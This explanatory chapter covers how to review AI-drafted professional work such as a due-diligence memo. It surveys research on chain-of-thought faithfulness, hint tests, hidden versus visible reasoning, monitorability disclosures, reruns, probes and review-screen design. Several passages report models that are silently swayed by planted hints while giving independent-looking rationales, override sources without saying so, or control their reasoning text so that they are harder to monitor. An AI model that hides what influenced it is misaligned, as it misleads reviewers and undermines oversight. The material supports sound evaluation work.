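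For most claims, the soundness of the stated reasoning matters most. If the lawyer can confirm every step, it makes little difference whether the tool followed those steps, just as a citation can support a claim without having influenced it. Faithfulness matters more when the reviewer can't check the steps and has to trust the process, or when the real reason is itself the problem. If a hiring tool marks an applicant down for her age but explains the rating with a sensible paragraph about her experience, checking the paragraph won't reveal the discrimination.

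### The hint test

The standard test of faithfulness plants an influence and then looks for it in the reasoning:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the answer changes from B to D, count the model as influenced. Set aside the cases where it stays at B or moves to A or C.
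4. Check whether the reasoning in the influenced cases acknowledges the professor.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which the stated reasoning acknowledges the influence. It covers one known influence at a time, and some answers may change by chance rather than because of the influence.

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that suggestions in a prompt, such as an answer from a supposed expert, could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. A 2025 Anthropic study tested six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old.

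*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts this history and repeats the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, the hints swayed between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers on average. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably have higher rates, and two models of the same size, 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

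The rate also depended on the hint and on how acknowledgements were identified. The next table gives results from two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other counted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three AI judges.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
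|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The reasoning nearly always mentioned the expert's opinion, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as relying on that opinion only about half the time. When a trace mentions the partner's remark and then gives a separate argument for the same conclusion, a reviewer can't tell which of them led to the conclusion.

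DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge counted more responses as acknowledgements. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a rate from one study to a different tool.

The two hints that Claude Sonnet 4 found were acknowledged least often are also the most like ordinary office work, where a draft may already contain a conclusion or a senior colleague may have expressed a view. The hints in the tests were always wrong, but a senior colleague is often right, which may make acknowledgement even less likely. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

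### Influences that arrive in a file

The partner's view might instead be in an email that the tool opens while searching. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this difference on 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model receives material that reveals the user's political leaning. The researchers put identical text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as if the model had looked it up.

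The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. This standard is stricter than in most hint tests, because a trace can include one mention of a preference and then only arguments for it. All 15 models met this standard less often when the preference came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also did worse when it had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it directly.

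Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between the two routes for only seven models. For some of those, the gap narrowed partly because unreported influence from the user's message became more common. Buyers therefore can't rely on a line in the tool's instructions to fix this. The log of opened files is a useful backup because it lists the partner's email even when the stated reasoning leaves it out.

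A model can also depart from a source it was supposed to follow. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined older models' reasoning on such tasks. When GPT-4o failed, its reasoning typically discussed the document's structure without mentioning that it was overriding the content. Claude Sonnet more often justified the override, for example by arguing that the source was misinformation. A reviewer who read only that justification might think it responsible, and would need the original instruction to see that the task was to report the source, not to judge it.

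### What the visible answer leaves out

Most reviewers never see a model's raw reasoning trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the hidden reasoning of the same 12 models with the answers users would see. It records where hint-related words appeared in 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
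|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A reviewer who saw the full trace would have had some sign of the hint in about 88% of these cases, compared with 33% for a reviewer who saw only the answer. The difference varied greatly between models. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the hidden reasoning contained a mention of the hint 93.0% of the time, but none of its 819 answers did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the hint was mentioned in the hidden reasoning but not in the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

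These figures count keywords, such as "expert" or "source", not honest admissions. The word "expert" might appear in a disagreement with the expert, and the search could miss a paraphrase. The overall pattern is still clear enough, though some of it has an innocent explanation, since an answer is much shorter than a trace and has to leave most of it out.

Young didn't test summaries. A summary can leave out doubts and, as Li and colleagues point out, make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. A reviewer who sees only a summary should treat an influence it doesn't mention as unresolved. The summary may also be missing, which doesn't mean that the model had nothing to reason about. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries did not arrive, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

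### What silence is worth

Suppose a remark like the partner's sways a tool's answer in 30 of every 100 tasks, and the reasoning acknowledges the remark's influence in 18 of those 30 (60%). Suppose also that the reasoning never credits the remark in the 70 tasks where it had no influence. Then 82 answers come without an acknowledgement, and 12 of them were swayed. If a reviewer finds no acknowledgement, the probability that the remark swayed the answer falls from 30% to about 15%.

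| Acknowledged when swayed | Swayed but silent | Not swayed | Probability of influence, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18 | 70 | 18 in 88, about 20% |
| 60% | 12 | 70 | 12 in 82, about 15% |
| 90% | 3 | 70 | 3 in 73, about 4% |

In general, if *s* is the share of answers swayed and *a* is the share of swayed answers with an acknowledgement, the probability of influence given silence is:

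*s*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *sa*)

The absence of any mention of the remark is therefore evidence that it didn't sway the answer, but most reviewers lack the number they need to judge how strong that evidence is. Young's keyword counts give a rough idea of how much it matters whether reviewers see the full trace or only the visible answer. If the remark sways 30% of answers, finding no mention of it in the full trace would lower the probability that it swayed a given answer from 30% to about 5%. Finding no mention in the visible answer would lower it only to about 22%.

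The result also depends on how often the remark sways the conclusion. If it does so in only five tasks in 100, then at a 60% acknowledgement rate, there is about a 2% chance that it swayed a conclusion whose stated reasoning doesn't mention it. The 30% used here is in line with the results for Young's hints, but those hints were deliberately misleading and the models were choosing between four options. A partner's passing comment may sway a legal memo more or less often.

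The calculation assumes that the reasoning never credits a remark that had no effect. The probabilities change if the reviewer counts every mention, including those that only reject the remark. Suppose 14 of the 70 cases that the remark didn't influence still mention it. The probability of influence would then be 56% when the reasoning mentions the remark (18 in 32) and about 18% when it doesn't (12 in 68). A reviewer should distinguish between reasoning that rejects the remark, such as "The partner expects termination, but clause 12 requires a majority", and reasoning that relies on it, such as "Given the partner's view, the customer can probably terminate".

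The probability of influence also differs from the probability of error, because the partner may be right. The calculation covers only an influence the reviewer has thought of, and a long file may contain several others.

### What developers disclose about newer models

More capable models do not automatically get better at acknowledging what influenced their answers. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, by making controlled changes to tasks, such as adding a hint, and having a second model judge from Astra's reasoning whether the change had affected the answer. In one set of health questions, called "Patient Opinion", the change shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave "an independent-looking rationale".

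Across OpenAI's wider set of tests, Astra's reasoning was generally less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and more often wrote almost none. The gap was smaller when the reasoning was longer. But on the "Patient Opinion" questions and one set of science questions, Astra's final answers mentioned using the added information more often than Sol's did. Reviewers who have access to both the reasoning and the final answer should therefore read both.

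Astra can also solve longer problems than Sol without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition maths problems and allowed no written reasoning. It measured a "time horizon", the working time of the problems a model solves about half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. If the result is even roughly right, a correct answer from Astra to a moderately hard problem is weaker evidence that the written steps produced the answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes more broadly that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

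Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". Being able to control its reasoning text does not show that the model misreports its reasons in ordinary work.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October. OpenAI and Anthropic both report tests of faithfulness, but they measure it differently, so a buyer can't compare their figures. Anthropic's scores show some unfaithful reasoning throughout, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not systematically report such tests in its safety reports, though it describes Gemini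 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models.

No company publishes a full set of tests. Davies and Bearman argue that a full set is necessary because reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways, and each test catches only some of them:

| How the reasoning misleads | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and justifies it afterwards | Plant a hint and look for an acknowledgement |
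| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Cut or damage the reasoning and see whether performance drops |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see | Rephrase the reasoning and see whether performance drops |

The hint test is probably the most useful one for a professional buyer, because the rationales that fail it look sound. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor how often its tool's reasoning acknowledges an influence, for which kinds of influence, and who judged the acknowledgements. Results for an earlier version of the model are of limited use.

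### When written reasoning is more informative

Reviewers should still consider a model's stated reasoning. Some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out steps, so the steps have to appear somewhere. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and tested it on Google's Gemini models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) extended the test to 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

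The researchers used simple hints, which gave a wrong answer directly, and complex hints, which required some calculation to reach a wrong answer. To make the comparison fairer, they gave each model 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly, and measured how often it chose the same wrong answer without a hint.

With simple hints, every model followed the hint more often than chance would explain, often without mentioning it. GPT-5.5 was the worst, silently following the hint 38 percentage points above its baseline rate of choosing the same option with no hint. With complex hints, silent following fell to near that baseline for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always acknowledged them.

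Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the other models were unable to work out the complex hints or were less willing to follow them once they had to reason in writing. Models also differ in when a task requires them to write out their reasoning. Most needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 barely did. Models usually acknowledged complex hints even when they could have worked them out silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect this habit comes from training, in which case different training could remove it.

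The lawyer should therefore learn more from the written reasoning behind some parts of a memo than others. If the tool calculates what the buyer would owe under 40 contracts with different penalty rates, the working probably contributed to the total, so a strange figure in it is worth investigating. But agreeing with a partner that a clause is "broad" requires no working, so the model could do it in one step and write a page of analysis afterwards.

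The hint tests mainly measure how often models leave out a real influence, and provide less evidence of how often they report one that wasn't there. So an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the influence affected the conclusion either, but it gives the reviewer something specific to check. If, according to the trace, the tool relied on the partner's view, the lawyer can read clause 12 with that view set aside.

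### Changing the input and running it again

A more direct way to find out whether the partner's remark mattered is to take it out and run the task again. Gema and colleagues included versions of their scenarios with no preference in them for much the same reason. In the data room, someone could:

1. Save the original input, including the instruction, the documents and the version of the model.
2. Make a copy that differs only in the suspected influence, here the partner's sentence.
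3. Run both versions several times, because the same input can produce different answers.
4. Compare the conclusions, ignoring differences in wording.

Suppose that in nine of ten runs with the partner's remark, and three of ten without it, the tool concludes that the customer can terminate. That is good evidence that the remark has an effect. If the counts were nine and seven, the difference could easily be chance, and the lawyers would need many more runs to detect an effect of that size. It would also help to test a third version, in which the partner expects that the customer *can't* terminate. If the conclusion matches the partner's expectation in both versions, the contract has little influence on it.

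The method works for many other influences. A hospital can remove an earlier diagnosis from a referral, and an employer can change only an applicant's age. Withholding a single document also works, unless it is the contract itself, which the tool needs to answer properly.

Rerunning the tool with changed input measures how the change affects its answers in general, so it can't prove what happened when the tool produced the lawyer's draft. If the tool searches for its own documents, it may also find different ones each time, so whoever runs the test should either use the same documents each time or compare the search logs. The test also doesn't show which answer is right, because the tool may make the same mistake however the input is changed.

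Twenty runs are too many for every claim in a memo, but a vendor or a firm could run this test once on a few hundred past tasks, with and without a senior colleague's opinion. The results would show how often the opinion changes the tool's conclusion and, when it does, how often the stated reasoning mentions it. These are the two rates used in the calculation above, measured on the firm's own tool and work.

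### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers could in principle examine a model's computation directly instead of relying on its stated reasoning. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of its research team on this subject, said of large language models in late 2025 that "nobody really knows how they work internally". However, the same page lists evidence that models have some ability to report on their internal states.

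Researchers commonly use probes, which are small programs trained to recognise a particular idea in a model's internal activity. Young describes work by Boppana and colleagues in which probes suggested that models often settle on an answer early but keep writing reasoning. This would explain how a trace can look like an investigation when the model has already chosen its answer.

Li and colleagues' experiments show how hard such evidence is to interpret. Their probes could detect from a model's activity whether its reasoning contained steps such as identifying a security flaw. But a program that read only the text did about as well, so the probes may only have picked up the words the model was processing. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to one of these steps, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed randomly chosen activity.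 This is weak evidence that the step mattered.

In a separate study of hints from an authority, researchers tried seven kinds of internal analysis and could not find a compact mechanism behind the changed answers. Their methods may have missed one, or the influence may be spread across the model.

These methods also need access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted product normally don't have. A law firm could use them on an open-weight model if it employed the right specialists. For now, rerunning is more practical for most organisations, and a reviewer without time for it has to work from the text on the screen.

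### What a reviewer may conclude

| What the reviewer finds | May conclude | May not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Every step checks out against the sources | The steps support the conclusion | The AI reached the conclusion by those steps |
| A step is wrong | The argument as written fails, and the conclusion needs another basis | The conclusion is false, or this step produced it |
| The reasoning says it relied on a colleague's view | Influence is likely, so check the point without that view | The view was the only influence, or the conclusion is wrong |
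| The reasoning mentions the view and then argues separately | The view was among the material the model processed | The separate argument decided the matter |
| The full trace never mentions the view | Influence is less likely than before, by an amount that depends on the tool | The view had no effect |
| The answer or summary never mentions the view | Influence is slightly less likely at most | The full trace doesn't mention it either |
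| There is no reasoning on the screen | Nothing about how the AI reached the answer | The AI did not reason, or the task was easy |
| The trace contains a long calculation that the model could not do without writing | The working probably contributed to the answer | The working lists everything that affected the answer |
| Repeated runs with and without the view agree | The view probably has no large effect on this task | The view has no effect at all, or the answer is right |

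## Arranging and testing the review screen

The lawyer reviewing the data-room memo could have a label, a source for every claim, a scope statement, a rationale and a log of everything the tool did. Reading all of it might take longer than reading the contracts, and the lawyer may have only half an hour. Someone has to decide what goes first on the screen, then test whether the arrangement helps reviewers catch mistakes.

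### What makes a check cheap

In early experiments on AI explanations, people who saw an explanation accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, or more often. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the reason was the effort of checking. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will neither check it nor do the task themselves.

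In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was sometimes wrong. For some participants, it also highlighted its route. In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people with the highlighting accepted fewer wrong exits, because seeing that a line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. When the AI wrote the same route out in words ("left, left, up" and so on), the benefit disappeared. Larger payments for correct answers also made people more careful.

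*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposed as a general rule that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper listed 29 earlier results. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three the AI's answer and confidence score produced the same kind of gain without any explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so the real split is probably less clear-cut.

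The experiment by Irons and colleagues on AI answers about science articles is a good later test because it measured time as well as mistakes.

| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 45.8 | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 | about 19% | about 16% |
| A language model's explanation | 25.4 | about 60% | about 2% |

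(The last two columns follow from the study's average accuracy and acceptance rates, if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.)

The explanation was the quickest to use, but people mostly read it instead of checking the answer. Showing people three paragraphs led them to reject more correct answers, possibly because the paragraphs did not always contain everything the answer relied on. A screen that shows a passage should therefore also link to the whole document.

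*Artificial intelligence in pathology* concludes that a tool saves no work if checking its output takes as much effort as doing the job without it. A tool that makes more mistakes may even be the better purchase if its mistakes are obvious.

### Sixty claims in thirty minutes

As an illustration, suppose the memo makes 60 claims and 5% of them are wrong, so we expect three errors. Suppose also that the lawyer has 30 minutes to check the claims, and that checking a wrong claim catches the error 90% of the time.

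| How the lawyer spends the time | Claims checked | Expected errors among them | Expected errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes each, claims chosen at random | 15 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 2 minutes each, claims chosen by flags that put 80% of the errors among them | 15 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 30 seconds each, every claim | 60 | 3 | 2.7 |

Cheaper checks and better flags each triple the number of errors caught, or more, without giving the lawyer another minute.

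Both improvements can fail. A lawyer who rushes will miss more errors, and the 30-second checks must still catch more than 72% of the errors to beat checking the flagged claims. The 15 flagged claims are a quarter of the memo, so if they contain only a quarter of the errors, the flags are no better than choosing claims at random.

Random checks have a further weakness: finding nothing proves little. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, give the formula. If a document has *n* claims and *f* of them are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *b* claims contains none of the wrong ones is:

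(*n* − *f* choose *b*) / (*n* choose *b*)

If a memo contains 60 claims and three are wrong, a reviewer who checks 15 at random has about a 41% chance of finding no errors. That chance rises to 46% if the reviewer fails to notice one in ten of the errors among the claims they check. If half of all such memos have no errors and the other half have three, then with that miss rate, finding no errors raises the chance that the memo is error-free from 50% to only about 69%.

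Longer documents make this worse. Bańka and Chudziak calculate that if half of all documents are faulty and each faulty one has two errors, a reviewer who wants to be 80% sure that a document has no errors must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, and find nothing wrong. If the reviewer checks the same number of claims in a longer document, the two errors are easier to miss and a clean result is less informative. The model assumes that every check is perfect and that all claims matter equally, neither of which is true of a legal memo. Still, it suggests that asking the tool for a shorter memo would improve review without new software.

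### An order for the screen

For the data room, the screen could look like this:

> **AI drafted this memo. It read 52 of 1,200 documents in full.** (show scope)
>
> **Check these first**
>
> 1. "No contract has a change-of-control clause."
> Doubt: 1,148 documents not read in full (show files)
> 2. "The customer can terminate the supply contract after the sale."
> Doubt: no search for later amendments (show clause 12)
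> 3. "The buyer would owe $2.1 million in penalties."
> Doubt: the total appears in no source (show calculation)
>
> **57 other claims** (show)
>
> Reasoning · Full log

The label and the scope come first because they affect how the lawyer should read the rest of the screen. A lawyer who knows that the tool read 52 documents will not accept any sentence that begins "No contract", because the tool may not have read every contract. The label and scope should fit on one line. A plain AI label does little to help people find errors, and longer background information, such as the source attributes in American health software, may go unread.

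The claims come next, in order of how much the firm stands to lose by skipping them. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that human fact-checkers, who also have more claims than time, often start with the most harmful ones. Harm alone isn't enough, because a very serious claim may be almost certainly right. A simple score multiplies the chance that a claim is wrong by the cost if it is, as in this made-up example:

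| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract has a change-of-control clause | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| The customer can terminate | 10% | 80 | 8 |
| The office lease ends in 2029 | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| The company's founder chose its logo | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |

If the software ranked by doubt alone, the logo would come second. Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but rating each as "high", "medium" or "low" would usually be enough. The firm can set the costs by type of claim. Software can estimate much of the doubt from simple facts, such as whether the tool opened the cited file or whether a figure appears in the cited passage.

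*U-Lens* (2026) tested this kind of ranking on 18 students and other young adults. They reviewed long AI answers with a limit of five checks each. One display labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other listed specific doubts in order of priority and explained each one. Both used the same sentence scores, though the second also marked smaller phrases and tensions between statements.

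With the ranked list, people finished in 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8 and used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on error-free statements, instead of 1.75. They judged 72.5% of the checked statements correctly, compared with 62.5% without the list, but with so few people that difference could be chance. The list may do more to direct reviewers' effort than to improve their judgement.

Marking some sentences also drew people's attention away from the rest. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". A reviewer who can make 15 checks could use three of them on claims picked at random from the unflagged list. If the reviewer keeps finding errors there, the flags are missing too many.

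The exact passage comes third, one click from the claim, because printing sixty passages in full would make the list hard to scan. But most people in the experiments on citations opened few sources or none, so the software could open the passages for the top few claims automatically. It can also gather evidence before the reviewer starts. In a study of 36 research papers, *FactReview* (2026) gave peer reviewers a report that compared each paper's claims with other publications and included the results of running its code. With the report, reviewers took 74.1% less time and identified 9.4 issues per paper instead of 5.6, though finding more issues is an improvement only if the issues are real.

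Reasoning and the full log come last. Explanations can persuade people before they have looked at the evidence, so the lawyer should read clause 12 before the tool's argument about it. Most of a log is useful only for finding faults in the system. One person interviewed by Naik and colleagues said that developers need detail to isolate bugs, while a summary serves users better.

The reviewer still needs access to the log. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, 20 regular users of AI agents judged whether an agent had completed an office task. Every run contained a mistake, either in the instruction or in what the agent did. People reached the right verdict in 15 of 23 sessions when they could open a diagram of the agent's steps, compared with 7 of 23 without it. The diagram helped most when the mistake was visible in the steps. When the instruction swapped two groups of articles, five of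 six people noticed with the diagram and one of six without. When the agent mistook a fictional town for a European one, three of six noticed with the diagram and two of six without.

How people used the display mattered even more. Those who looked only at the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and neither of the two people who looked only at the diagram was right. Those who compared sources, such as the instruction and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. They may have done better because they were more careful in general, and because every run was faulty, someone who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly. The result is still a good reason to link each claim to its own step in the log, so that the lawyer can compare the two without reading the rest of the log.

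### Making reviewers think first

A screen can also make reviewers do some work before they can accept an answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing. In the simplest version, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. For the supply contract, the lawyer would see clause 12 and the terms of the sale, write down whether the customer can terminate, and only then see the memo's conclusion.

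Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, studied trainee teachers at a Chinese university who read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation and could then revise, while another saw the recommendation first. Half the recommendations were misleading. In those cases, people who had answered first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason, and they were much less likely to copy the recommendation completely.

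When the recommendation was good, the people who had answered first did slightly worse. The difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.82, 95% interval 0.60 to 1.13), but the study was too small to rule out a real disadvantage.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with clinicians, gives more reason to worry about that drawback. Clinicians scored 85% on diagnostic cases when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first. That gap could be chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored 87% by itself and clinicians without it scored 75%, so there was less bad advice to resist than in Yan's experiment.

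The AI's error rate could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose that judging first raises a reviewer's accuracy by 15 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 3 points when the AI is right.

| How often the AI is wrong | Gain on wrong answers | Loss on right answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in Yan's experiment | 7.5 points | 1.5 points | 6 points better |
| 5%, as in the 60-claim memo | 0.75 points | 2.85 points | 2.1 points worse |

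The two effects balance when the AI is wrong about one time in six. An organisation could reasonably accept a small overall loss if a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary correction, as it might with a drug dose.

Judging first also takes time. At one minute a claim, the lawyer would need an hour for the memo before checking anything. It makes more sense to require judging first only for two or three claims where a mistake would do serious harm, preferably ones on which the tool has a poor record.

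Other forcing measures have a mixed record. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that they have reduced automation bias in some decision tasks, but that three of them failed to do so among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), such measures tend to make people accept fewer wrong answers without making them better at telling wrong answers from right ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have. *Who Does What?* adds that doctors can develop "alert fatigue" and stop paying attention because they see so many prompts.

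The kind of question reviewers are asked also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Some first answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if a step changed, some both kinds, and some neither. People asked only about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people asked only what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people asked no questions. Asking both kinds didn't help.

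Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, but when they adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, those questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions at all. That result is hard to reconcile with the recommendation. Participants also thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

Having people think before they consult the AI may also have a longer-term benefit. In the writing experiment in *Borrowed or kept?*, people who had to adopt the AI's output reasoned worse without it 20 minutes later than people who had never used it, but people who had to commit to a position before consulting it did not. A firm that wants its junior lawyers to be able to review memos in five years might accept some delay to have them think first.

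### Testing a screen with seeded errors

Since people often prefer the display that helps them less, the firm should measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch. It can do so with seeded errors:

1. Take past memos that somebody has already checked in full.
2. Plant errors in copies of them, and keep a list.
3. Assign reviewers at random to the old screen or the new one, with their usual time limit.
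4. Count the errors they catch, the correct claims they wrongly reject or change, and the minutes they spend.
5. Show the reviewers the list afterwards and delete the copies, so that no planted error reaches a client.

The firm needs all three measures because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting every claim, and may catch most errors by working very slowly. Overall accuracy isn't a substitute. It barely differed between the three displays that Irons and colleagues tested, even though people who saw the explanation missed far more errors.

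The errors should include several types, because a screen can help with one and not another:

| Planted error | Example | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail | The notice period is 60 days, not 30 | The reviewer corrects or questions the number |
| Wrong source | A claim about one contract cites clause 12 of another | The reviewer notices that the passage is about a different customer |
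| Source that does not support the claim | The clause covers late payment, but the memo cites it for termination | The reviewer rejects the citation or the claim |
| Omission | The memo leaves out an amendment that removes the right to terminate | The reviewer adds it or asks about it |
| Overstated coverage | "No contract" when the tool read only some of them | The reviewer narrows the claim |
| Faulty step | 600 of 1,200 shares counts as a majority | The reviewer rejects the step |

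Omissions are easy to leave out of a test because there is no sentence to alter, but they may be the most common real mistake. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* used 127 planted errors in one part of the study, then found 117 real errors in 800 consecutive radiology reports. Omissions were the most common type of real error.

Whoever runs the test also has to decide in advance whether a vague doubt counts as catching an error. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants reviewed AI responses with planted violations of their own instructions. In the group whose AI asked no clarifying questions, people named the violation in 38% of the faulty responses. They later reported having noticed it in 50%, and having at least suspected something in 73%. Hindsight may explain some of the gap. But a suspicion protects no one if the reviewer doesn't mention it,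 so the test should count what people report. The screen should also make it easy to mark a claim as doubtful without explaining why.

In the same study, when the AI asked clarifying questions, people reported 23% of the violations related to its questions and 37% of the others. Perhaps people assumed that a tool that had asked about a requirement would follow it. A firm whose tool asks such questions should include some planted errors related to them in its tests.

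#### How many errors to plant

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors with the old screen and 20 of 40 with the new one. That looks like a large improvement, from 30% to 50%. The usual 95% interval for the difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* errors, is:

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

Here the interval runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points, so the new screen might be far better or no better. Quadrupling the number of errors to 160 for each screen, with the same rates, would only halve the width of the interval, to about 10 to 30 points, but the firm could then be fairly confident of a real improvement.

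The formula treats every planted error as a separate piece of evidence. If four people each review ten errors, one unusually careful person can shift the whole result, so the true uncertainty is greater than the formula gives. A better test would have many reviewers check a few errors each, or have everyone use both screens on different memos, with half starting on each screen.

Realistic tests take a lot of reviewing time. If 5% of claims are wrong, the firm would need 3,200 claims to include 160 errors. At 30 seconds a claim, that is almost 27 hours of reviewing for each screen. Most experiments save time by planting errors more densely. The radiology researchers did this, and warn that their results reflect performance under stress and not how common errors are in practice. Reviewers who keep finding errors may also stay more alert than they would on a normal day. A firm can plant extra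 errors to compare the screens, then run a smaller test with mostly clean memos to see whether reviewers still catch the few errors in them.

A firm testing a review screen should include reviewers who skip the supporting information in its results, because it needs to know what happens with all its own reviewers. Irons and colleagues dropped articles on which people had opened too little of the supporting information or had finished in under 30 seconds. That made sense for learning what the information does when people use it.

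### Signs that review has become a formality

A screen that did well in a test can still fail once people get used to it. The software's ordinary records can show when this may be happening.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept nearly every claim | The drafts are very good | Have a second person fully check a few accepted drafts |
| Nobody opens the sources | The passage is already on the screen, or the reviewer knows the document | Plant a few wrong-source errors |
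| Approval comes sooner than anyone could read the text | The reviewer read it earlier, or on paper | Ask, and compare with the length of the draft |
| Reviewers change only spelling and layout | The facts are right | Look for known errors that got through |

Simple arithmetic helps detect the first and third signs. If 5% of claims are wrong and the errors fall at random, fewer than one in 20 memos of 60 claims will be free of errors, so a reviewer who approves nearly every memo unchanged must be missing many errors. A 3,000-word memo takes about 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, before any checking, so somebody should ask why if the record shows approval after three minutes. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted clinical note.

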